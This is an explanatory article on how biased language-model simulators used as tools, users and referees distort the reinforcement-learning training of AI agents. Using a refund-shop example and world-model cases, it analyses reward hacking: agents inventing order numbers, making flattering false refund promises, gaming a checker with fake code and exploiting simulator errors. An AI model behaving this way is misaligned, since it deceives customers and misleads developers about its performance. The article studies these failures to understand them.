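# Risks of training AI agents in environments simulated by biased language models

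## How a language model serves as a training environment

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning. They let the agent attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This requires something to answer the agent's tool calls, someone to play the user, and a way to score the attempts. Since 2025, many developers have used a second language model, the simulator, for some or all of these jobs. A simulator is cheap and flexible, but if it consistently differs from the real tools, users, or scoring it replaces, the agent can learn from those differences.

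### A shop, a customer and a refund

The retail version of *τ-bench* (2024), a common test of customer-service agents, simulates an online shop. It has an orders database, Python functions that read and change it, a document of store rules, and a customer whose instructions the agent cannot read. For example, the customer might want to return a lamp from a two-item order and get the money back on the original card.

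*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning to describe a training environment as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of *states*. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, a state consists of the databases and a log of everything that has happened so far. A is the set of *actions*, and the shop agent can either call a tool or send the customer a message. After each action, the agent receives an *observation*, which is an order record, an error, or the customer's reply. T is the transition rule, which governs which state follows a given state and action. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes that this rule is deterministic for τ-bench's database, where the same refund on the same order always has the same effect, and partly random for the customer, who may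 answer the same question in different ways.

R gives the *reward*, a number that scores what happened. In the shop, it might be 1 if the database ends up recording the right refund and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. A *rollout* is one complete run, from the customer's greeting to the end of the conversation. The last symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that shrinks later rewards, so training aims to maximize r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.95, a refund that succeeds ten steps from now counts about 60% as much as one that succeeds immediately. Many language-model setups drop discounting and give one score at the end.

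The agent never sees the whole state, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process. It can access the database only through tools, so it cannot see an order until it looks it up, and the customer reveals their wishes gradually. A good policy therefore has to use some actions to find out which order and item the customer means and whether it arrived. Whether the agent learns to do this depends on what happens during training when it skips these checks.

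### One training step with a language model in every role

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one small model, Qwen3-8B, performs every role except the agent's, with no real database or customer. The system's tools came from a public catalogue, not a shop, but the prompts could be used almost unchanged for the lamp refund.

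The simulating model first writes a task. Its prompt describes some tools (names and parameters only, with no working code) and gives some difficulty settings. The model writes the customer's goal, a note on how expert the customer is, the tools a good agent should call, and an opening message such as "Hi, something's off with my order, can you help?" The agent receives the opening message, the tool list and a general instruction. The simulating model then takes on other roles, each set by a different prompt.

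| Role | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order database (simulated environment) | The rollout so far, the agent's tool call, the tool descriptions, the customer's goal | An invented order record, or an error message |
| Customer (simulated user) | The opening message, the goal, the customer's expertise, the tool descriptions, the rollout so far, the agent's latest message | Usually one to three sentences, or an empty reply that ends the conversation |
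| Referee | The complete rollout, the goal, the customer's expertise, the tool descriptions, the expected tool calls, one to five criteria | A score of 1, 0 or −1, with a sentence or two of reasoning |

The order isn't stored anywhere outside the simulator's prompt, so if the agent looks it up twice, the lamp's price stays the same only because the first answer is still there. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, also describes the language model as maintaining state implicitly, through its context window.

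The prompts also include information that the real counterparts would lack, such as the customer's goal when the model simulates an order database, or a list of the agent's tools when it simulates the customer. This helps the agent learn. When Tang and colleagues removed the customer's goal from the simulator's prompts, the trained agent's score on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use fell from 46.38 to 43.00. But the extra information also lets the simulator respond more favorably to the agent than a real database or customer would.

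The scores then have to change the agent. Tang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which runs the same task several times from the same start (eight times here, with sixteen tasks in each training step) and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Say three attempts at the lamp refund score 1, two score 0 and three score −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the good attempts get +1.15 and the bad ones −1.15. Training raises the probability of every word the agent produced in the good attempts and lowers it for the bad ones, with a limit on how far one step can push the policy and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO never measures whether an attempt was good in absolute terms. A referee's error that lifts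 all eight scores equally cancels out, while an error that lifts three of them reinforces whatever those three had in common. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps, and Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, warn that tiny random differences between a judge's scores can turn into unstable or contradictory updates.

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning and often comes before it. Developers collect transcripts of tasks done well and train the model to raise the probability of each word that the agent in the transcript produced. The model makes no attempts of its own and receives no reward. Simulators can generate the transcripts. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a simulated user, a tool simulator and a judge produce scored conversations for later fine-tuning.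 The tool simulator must stay consistent with a separate record of the world. An agent trained on such transcripts can copy their bad habits, but it cannot discover new weaknesses in the simulator because it never interacts with it, as it would thousands of times under reinforcement learning.

### Executable software and real people

The main alternative to a simulated environment is executable code. In τ-bench, a refund is a Python function that changes a database entry, and its effect depends on the order number, not on how confident the agent sounds. Developers often combine the two approaches. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b played the customer, while ordinary code ran the shop and a yes-or-no check of the database determined the reward. The language model's peculiarities could therefore affect the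 agent only through the conversation.

A language model can also write the environment's code once, after which the environment runs without the model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with having the model predict each response afresh. Code written by a model can be wrong too, but its mistakes stay the same from run to run, so a developer can read, replay and fix them. However, someone must construct each environment separately, and the approach works only in domains with precise rules, which a refund procedure has but an annoyed customer's behavior lacks.

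Real people would be the most realistic customers, but training an agent with them would be impractical. Tang and colleagues' 200 training steps come to 25,600 rollouts, which at five minutes each would take over 2,100 hours of customers' time to train one small model. GRPO also needs all eight attempts at a task to start from the same point, and a person can't forget what they said in an earlier attempt. Researchers do use people for comparison. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers on the same τ-bench tasks.

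### Why developers simulate, and how common it is

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), another survey, lists four problems with training in real environments: trial and error is slow and expensive, some mistakes cannot be undone, feedback arrives only after the agent acts, and it is hard to run many copies at once. For example, an agent learning to handle refunds on a live system would issue many incorrect refunds before it learned to do so correctly.

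Simulating tools with a language model also reduces engineering work. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with more than 5,000 tools, and building and maintaining working versions of that many would be a large project. Their simulator replays a recorded tool response where one exists and generates one where none does. Simulation can also shorten training. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in 30 hours on one eight-GPU machine, compared with 170 hours for EnvScaler, a method whose environments are programs.

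When a language model acts as the referee that grades an agent's work, the choice of model is mostly about money. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) used GRPO to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. On a sample of the medical tasks, grading a thousand answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. At those prices, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 or about $43, which gives developers a strong incentive to use the cheaper referee, whatever its faults.

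*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) gives scale and control, rather than cost, as the reason to simulate environments. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions to build language models that simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. A developer can specify special conditions in the simulator's prompt, such as a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. Developers can generate thousands of rare problems like this one, and can rehearse operations that would be irreversible in a real system.

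Zhang and colleagues, who build such systems, call simulation by language model the "dominant paradigm" for tool environments, though this is their judgement rather than a count. Li and colleagues date the field's rapid expansion to 2025 and include systems such as DreamGym and Simia in it. According to Zhang and colleagues, *MUA-RL* (2025) was the first work to put simulated users inside the reinforcement-learning loop. Large developers use simulation too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a pipeline for its Kimi K2 model in which agents worked in simulated environments with simulated users and a language model judged the results. This pipeline covers all three roles, but its purpose was to synthesise training data.

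### Bias, random error and exploitation

Tang and colleagues argue that a simulator's responses have to be reasonable and consistent but don't have to be right. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle and the simulator reports light rain, it hardly matters whether it is actually raining there, since the agent is learning to pick the tool, fill in the city and date, and read the result. This argument seems persuasive for facts that don't depend on what the agent did, but it is much weaker when the response should depend on whether the agent acted correctly. If a simulated database returns a plausible order for any order number, an invented number works as well as a correct one, and the agent has no reason to prefer the correct one.

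That is an example of simulator bias, a systematic rather than random difference between what the simulator does and what the real software, person or fair grader would do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error for referees by comparing good attempts with other good attempts, and bad with bad. Within each group, the error is systematic if the chance of a wrong verdict depends on either the task or what the agent wrote, and random if it depends on neither.

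The distinction matters because of some simple arithmetic, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in a review of 58 studies. Let r* be the fair reward, 1 or 0, and r̃ the referee's. If the referee wrongly passes a share ρ⁺ of bad attempts and wrongly fails a share ρ⁻ of good ones, then on average

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

If the referee passes 20% of bad attempts (ρ⁺ = 0.2) and fails 10% of good ones (ρ⁻ = 0.1), bad attempts average a reward of 0.2 and good ones 0.9. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but good attempts still score higher, and GRPO removes the constant 0.2 when it subtracts the group mean. Random error therefore mostly slows learning, although Gupta and Joshi find that it also lowers final accuracy under a fixed training budget. This reasoning fails when the errors depend on something the agent controls. If a referee passes every reply that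 opens with an apology, ρ⁺ rises to 1 for those replies, and training pushes the agent towards apologising.

Biases vary widely in how they affect the agent. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and planted faults in an otherwise correct checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as with a faultless checker. When it passed anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy stalled at 64.3% because nearly every attempt earned full reward, which left little to learn from.

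The shop example shows the same distinction between exploitation and adaptation. Suppose again that the simulated database returns an order for any number. A policy that makes up order numbers instead of asking for them exploits this flaw, because it saves a turn and still collects its reward. The policy doesn't need to intend this. It may invent a number by chance in one attempt, and if that attempt scores well, GRPO makes the behavior more likely. Suppose instead that the database works correctly but the simulated customer always gives the order number in the first message. A policy that never asks for the number has adapted to that customer, and it earned its rewards fairly given how the customer behaves.

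Either agent may perform worse in a real shop than in simulation. Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), its score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. The gap can be large for both agents, so its size alone doesn't show which fault an agent has. A careful reader of the training transcripts could catch the invented order number, but couldn't see that the other agent never learned to ask for the number, because it never needed to ask in training. That fault appears only when a customer doesn't volunteer the number.

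## The routes by which a simulator's bias reaches the agent

One shop agent learned to invent order numbers and another never learned to ask for them. Both got the habit from a simulator, and the equation behind the training update shows the ways this can happen. In the notation of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a rollout is a sequence o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, a_T. Here o₀ is the task prompt, each a_t is something the agent wrote, and each later o_t is something that came back, such as an order record or a customer's reply. The agent writes a_t after reading the history h_t = (o₀, a₀, …, o_t). If θ stands for the weights of the agent's network, the probability of a whole rollout τ is

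p_θ(τ) = P_task(o₀) · ∏ π_θ(a_t | h_t) · ∏ P_env(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

Training looks for the change in θ that raises the expected reward. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, and the terms for the task and the environment then drop out of the derivative because they don't contain θ. What is left is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ].

The factor ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the change in weights that would make the agent's output a_t more likely in situation h_t. The advantage A_t, which GRPO sets to the same value for every step of an attempt, determines the strength and direction of that change. The simulator can supply everything in the expression except the agent's outputs a_t.

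| Route | Where it enters | Example from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Extra terms that train the agent to write text a simulator wrote or shaped | Example transcripts in which the agent always promises a refund within a day |
| Observations | o₁, o₂ and so on, which determine the histories h_t | A simulated database that finds an order for any number |
| Scores | A_t | A referee that passes any reply containing an apology |
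| Tasks | o₀, the start of every history | Invented customers who always have a receipt |

Liu and colleagues classify the same failures by whether the simulation differs from reality in its observations, actions, transitions or rewards. The two schemes are compatible. For example, if a simulated tool reports a refund that a real shop would have blocked, the error is in the transition and reaches the agent as an observation.

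### Imitation and loss masking

The policy gradient has no term for the simulator's words, but the training code has to exclude them explicitly. The training software receives each rollout as one long string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which mixes the agent's text with the environment's. If the software computes its loss (the quantity that training reduces) over the whole string, the agent also learns to write the environment's text, such as order records and customer complaints.

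Loss masking prevents an agent from being trained to reproduce text that its environment returns. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine, and excluded the tokens the search engine returned from both the training objective and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The agent can still read the masked text. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which applies the method to database queries, keeps the returned rows in the model's context so that later steps can use them, but excludes them from the loss.

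Masking also helps keep training stable. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replaced the search engine with a language model and masked the documents it wrote, because training on text the agent doesn't control can make learning unstable. *SSRL* (2025) found that masking improved performance even when the agent generated its own search results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats masking as a strict rule for both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

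*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that masking closes the imitation route during reinforcement learning. The paper trained agents to work in a computer terminal and measured how well they predicted the terminal's output. Ordinary GRPO, which masks that output in the loss, barely changed their predictions, although the agents solved more tasks.

Some developers now remove the mask on purpose. ECHO adds a small loss on the terminal's output, on the theory that an agent will choose commands better if it can predict their results. With it, Qwen3-14B solved 10.79% of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks, compared with 5.17% for GRPO alone. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask only during fine-tuning. This made little difference at first, but after the same GRPO training a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of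 tasks instead of 5.6%. These gains came from terminal output, which is a true record of what each command did. With a simulator, the same loss would train the agent to predict output that the simulator made up.

Masking is also limited in supervised fine-tuning because it sorts text by speaker, and one model may have written every speaker's part. Li and colleagues describe Simia, in which a single language model generates the request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses. Even when the responses are masked, the agent learns to copy how that model portrays an agent, along with any traits that the text carries without visible signs.

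### Observations and the situations an agent practises

Even when the simulator's tokens are masked out of the loss, they still determine which situations the agent practices. The policy gradient is averaged over rollouts that occur in training, so if simulated customers never come back to complain about a broken promise, no update trains the agent to handle such a complaint. Its response to one then depends on what it generalizes from other conversations.

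ZeroSearch uses this route deliberately. The simulator's prompt contains the question, the correct answer and an instruction to write five "useful" or "noisy" documents, so changing one word changes what the agent has to cope with. The chance of noisy documents at step i of m is

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s)(4^{i/m} − 1)/3,

where p_s and p_e are the chances at the start and end. Halfway through training, the chance has made only a third of its planned change, so most of the difficulty arrives late.

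Since the simulator has the answer, it might supply it even when the agent's query is poor. If so, this did little harm in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They tested every agent on real Google results, and agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as those trained with real search, while agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better. However, the questions had short factual answers. A poor search query can still return useful results, but a wrong order number is less likely to retrieve the right record from a shop's database.

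Observations can also become less reliable as training proceeds, which Li and colleagues call hallucination drift. The agent reaches states unlike any in the simulator's training data, and the simulator's responses there stop resembling those of a real environment. If some of those false responses lead to reward, the agent can learn to seek them out, which is called model exploitation.

### Scores and the flattering promise

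A biased score affects the agent more directly, and training can make the effect larger than the original bias. In an example with invented numbers, a customer asks for a refund that the store's rules forbid. The agent can correctly refuse, or it can flatter the customer and promise a refund that will never arrive. The reward is 1 if the customer is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The false promise satisfies the simulated customer 90% of the time, and the refusal does so 50% of the time. For real customers, the figures are 40% and 60%.

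Suppose that training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the old one, and β sets how much that distance costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response y. Rearranging gives

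π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If the starting model makes the promise half the time, the odds of a promise after training are exp((0.9 − 0.5)/β) to 1. That is about 1.5 to 1 for β = 1 and 55 to 1 for β = 0.1.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent makes the false promise | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| Simulated customers satisfied | 70% | 74% | 89% |
| Real customers satisfied | 50% | 48% | 40% |
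| Sim-to-real gap | 20 points | 26 points | 49 points |

The simulator is the same in every column. It overrates promises by 50 points and underrates refusals by 10, so the average error is 20 points for an agent that does each half the time. Training moves the agent towards the response that the simulator overrates, so the average error climbs towards 50 points. A developer watching only the simulated customers would see satisfaction rise from 70% to 89%. The same training on real customers' reactions, with β = 0.1, would have cut promises to 12% and raised real satisfaction to 58%.

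A small bias can have nearly the same effect as a large one. If the simulated customer preferred the promise by only 2 percentage points, the agent would promise 55% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, but 88% of the time with β = 0.01. Some training recipes omit the penalty, as Shrivastava and colleagues do by default. Under the formula, the agent then promises every time, however slight the preference, though a real training run may stop well before that point.

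Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. For a behavior that each response either shows or doesn't, training at the optimum changes its frequency by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here p is the behavior's frequency before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses with and without the behavior, and Z is the average over all its responses. The factor p(1 − p) means that training barely amplifies a behavior that the starting model almost never shows. Because the exponentials give the highest-scoring responses the most weight, false promises could spread under strong optimization even if they scored worse than refusals on average, as long as a few phrasings scored extremely well.

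Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models, which predict human preferences. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. Those reward models learned from people's judgements, but the mathematics applies equally to scores from a simulated customer or referee.

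### GenEnv and tasks pitched at the agent's level

In the refund example, someone also has to decide how often customers ask for forbidden refunds. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a language model and trains it alongside the agent. Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In each round the simulator writes a batch of tasks, often several variations on one original. For each task it writes a goal, tool descriptions, constraints and a way to check the answer, such as a reference answer or the exact tool call expected. The agent attempts the tasks and earns a reward of 1 for an exact match on a tool call, or a similarity score between 0 and 1 for free text. Standard GRPO then uses these rewards to update the agent.

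The simulator's reward depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent solves k of n variations, its success rate is p̂ = k/n, and the simulator receives

R_env = exp(−κ(p̂ − 0.5)²),

where κ sets how sharply the reward falls away from its peak at 50%. The system then fine-tunes the simulator on its own tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It leaves out any batch with a success rate below 40% or above 60%, and a penalty keeps the simulator close to its original version. The policy gradient assumed that the supply of tasks did not depend on the agent's weights. In GenEnv it does, from one round to the next, so a bias in the simulator and a weakness in the agent can reinforce each other.

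The target is 50% because the learning signal is largest there. When an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), and Guo and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the update is roughly proportional to this variance. The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero when the agent always passes or always fails. They also prove that, with enough attempts, the simulator's reward correctly ranks kinds of task by their distance from the target, but the guarantee is loose. If two kinds of task differ by 30 percentage points in their distance from 50%, it takes about 220 attempts at each to guarantee a less than 5% chance of ranking them wrongly.

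GenEnv reports that its agent averaged 53.6 over five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the untrained model, and that its score on the household-task benchmark ALFWorld rose from 14.2 to 54.5. Part of this gain may come from training on the 544 original tasks. Comparisons between task generators better isolate the simulator's contribution. GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version that wrote new tasks every round but never trained its simulator. It also scored 0.458 on a validation set, against 0.438 for training on a fixed set of tasks that was about 3.3 times as large and written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% to roughly 40–60%, while the responses the tasks required grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth round.

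These results support the claim that matching difficulty to the agent makes training more efficient. They provide less evidence about bias, because the simulator's reward doesn't depend on whether a task is realistic or its answer key correct. A 50% success rate can mean that a task is moderately hard, or that its answer key arbitrarily counts only one of two acceptable answers as correct. The simulator earns full reward for the second kind of task, even though the agent learns nothing useful from it.

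A related system shows that answer keys can deteriorate badly during training. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied a problem-writing model trained alongside a problem-solving one, and used GPT-4.1-mini to check the writer's answers. The share judged correct fell from 81.4% in the first round to 45.5% in the second and 38.0% in the fifth. Some of this decline may reflect harder problems, which the writer and the checker are both more likely to get wrong. Still, a solver trained on such answers would often lose reward for correct solutions.

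### Situations that a generator may never produce

A task-writing model's biases limit the range of tasks before the agent begins training. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that these models favor clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) measured an imbalance in tasks generated for agents that operate apps: 57% involved one app, 29% two and 14% three. The imbalance grew when the developers kept only the tasks that a teacher model completed successfully. As the paper notes, real requests may be uneven too, so the figures alone don't prove a bias. But the filtering removes tasks because the teacher fails them, even if real users need them done.

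Training the generator to hit a target success rate can narrow its output further. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) rewarded a generator for tasks that a solver would complete in one to three of eight attempts, as estimated by a small predictor. Many of the resulting tasks belonged to one family. When the researchers rewarded a generator only through a second predictor, meant to steer it away from that family, it switched to easy text-manipulation exercises, and 99.9% of its valid tasks shared a single topic. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) calls this narrowing the main failure of systems that write their own problems. It found that penalizing repeated wording did not prevent the narrowing, and instead rewarded generators for covering a prepared map of topics, which helps only with topics already on the map.

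GenEnv's variations on existing tasks and its penalty for drift probably limit such a collapse. But Guo and colleagues track the curriculum by response length and success rate, and both could look normal while the range of tasks shrank. In the shop, a simulator could meet its target by writing ever more complicated item exchanges, without ever writing a customer who lies, changes their mind or asks for something impossible.

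GenEnv's success-rate filter also excludes tasks the agent always fails and tasks it always passes, both of which matter for safety. If the agent always fails to recognize a fraudulent claim, for example, the simulator is not trained to write more tasks like it. Since both models start from the same weights, they may also share an error about the store's rules. If the simulator writes that error into the answer key, the agent passes every time and training corrects neither model.

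Requests in languages other than English are a simple example of a missing situation. Liu and colleagues report tests in which agents understood a request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the software expected English. GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% for requests in English and 28.5% for requests in Chinese, while Qwen3-Next-80B's was 5.5% in English and 46.5% in Chinese. A generator that creates only English-speaking customers would never expose this fault.

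Even a generator that produces every situation can produce them in the wrong proportions. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift matters when the agent cannot see a relevant fact and has to rely on how common it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of real customers who report a missing parcel are lying. Honest claims are easy to handle, so a generator that aims for the agent to succeed on 50% of tasks might make half of the claims false. An agent trained on those tasks would have reason to demand proof from everyone, and in a real shop 95% of the people it challenged would be telling the truth.

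## What happens when policies train inside imperfect models

Researchers trained agents inside learned models of games and robots for years before they used language models as simulators, and the models' errors affected what those agents learned too. A *world model* is a learned transition model in which an agent plans or trains. The survey *World Models* (2026) still describes model exploitation as a central concern. In model exploitation, a policy gains reward through the world model's errors. Research on world models includes a demonstration of this problem and, since 2026, a mathematical account of when it can occur.

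### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) demonstrated this problem in *World Models* using VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. In the scenario they used, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. The task counts as solved if the average over 100 games is above 750.

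Their system had three parts. One network compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network used those numbers, the player's action and its memory of the game so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Both networks learned from 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. The third part was the policy, a tiny controller with 1,088 weights that chose the actions. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of these weights and favored those that kept the player alive longest. The controller trained only inside the world model and played the real game afterwards.

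In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. This doesn't work in real Doom. It worked in the world model because the model only approximated the game and couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, and some sequences of movements led it to predict a future with no fireball.

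Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller's inputs included the second network's memory, which is like letting a player see the game engine's internal variables. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

They then varied how random the world model was. The second network predicted a range of possible next frames and picked one by chance. A setting called temperature, which language models also have, controlled how often it picked an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

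| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game | Sim-to-real gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A player who moves at random averages 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did worse than random play. A developer who chose among the five by simulated score would have picked the worst one. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in training, because the real game was more predictable than the simulated one. It also beat the top public leaderboard score of 820. The controller trained at 1.30 scored lower in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, but its results varied less from game to game.

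At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the world model had a different fault from the vanishing fireballs. Its monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have earned a nearly perfect score and there was nothing to learn. That controller resembles the shop agent that never learned to ask for an order number because its customers always volunteered one. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the controller's own movements caused the errors that it benefited from. The table also doesn't show that Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best temperature only by testing in the real game. Such testing is harder for a developer who uses a simulator because real trials are expensive or dangerous.

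Agents exploit hand-written simulators too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. In one, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes to get over walls, because the software let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. In another case, agents being trained to fight battles in the game StarCraft II earned rising rewards by leaving the area in which they had control, after which the game's competent built-in AI took over and won. The researchers had assumed from the rewards that the agents were learning to fight. They fixed the problem by changing the rule for what happened at the boundary, but a world model has no such rule to edit, since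 its errors are spread across the weights of a network.

### Why training leads a policy away from the data

A world model is most accurate in situations that are common in its training data, but a policy tends to encounter less common situations as it improves. The random player in VizDoom survived for about a tenth of the maximum time on average. It tried every action but rarely produced the long, purposeful sequences of movements that a skilled player would. As the controller learned to survive longer, the world model had to predict the results of behavior that was rare in its training data.

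Training also favors errors that make an approach look better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop agent can handle a complaint in ten ways, each of which satisfies 50% of real customers. The simulator's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 2 percentage points for five familiar approaches and 20 points for five unfamiliar ones. The approach with the highest estimate will then be an unfamiliar one about 95% of the time, and its estimate will be about 23 points too high on average. An agent that chooses whatever scores best in simulation will therefore usually choose an approach for which the simulator is least accurate, even though the simulator doesn't overestimate approaches in general.

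In a real shop, training would correct this mistake, because an agent that tried an overrated approach would earn less than expected and learn to use it less. In a fixed simulator, the approach earns the same inflated reward every time, so training makes it more common. Underestimates can also persist, because an agent that rarely uses an underrated approach has few chances to learn that it works. The agent then misses out on a useful approach, but it isn't rewarded for doing something that fails.

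*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which agents exploit the model mostly where data is thin and the model is uncertain, and gives the example of an agent that teleports through the walls of a simulated maze. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews a milder case, in which robots planned their movements with a network that predicted what the camera would see next. The planner sometimes exploited inaccuracies in the predictions, which made performance inconsistent, but the robots still learned to put an apple on a plate and fold a pair of shorts.

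These examples suggest using simulated experience only where the world model has enough data to support it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of world models for robots, recommends this but warns that meeting this condition does not establish that the policy will do better in reality. Other researchers train several world models and penalize the policy for entering situations where the models' predictions disagree, or keep simulated rollouts short.

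### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The 2026 paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether a world model can be wrong without being exploitable. It compares how two transition models rank policies. Let J_T(π) be the average discounted reward that policy π earns under transition model T. If T is the real environment and T′ the simulated one, the pair is exploitable when there are two policies π and π′ such that

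J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in simulation. For example, suppose π asks the shop's customer for an order number and gets the refund through at step 4, while π′ saves a step by inventing a number. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the refund, π earns 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 and π′ earns 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 in a simulator that finds an order for any number. In a real shop, π still earns 0.81 but π′ earns nothing.

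This definition concerns the order in which a simulator ranks policies, not the accuracy of their scores. A simulator that halved every policy's reward would be very inaccurate but would still identify the best policy, while one that was off by only 1% could rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

The paper's main result is that almost every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense. The exceptions are *trivial* transition models, under which all the policies earn the same reward, and pairs of *equivalent* transition models, which rank all the policies in the same order. Any non-trivial, non-equivalent pair is exploitable, provided that the set of available policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without producing a policy outside the set.

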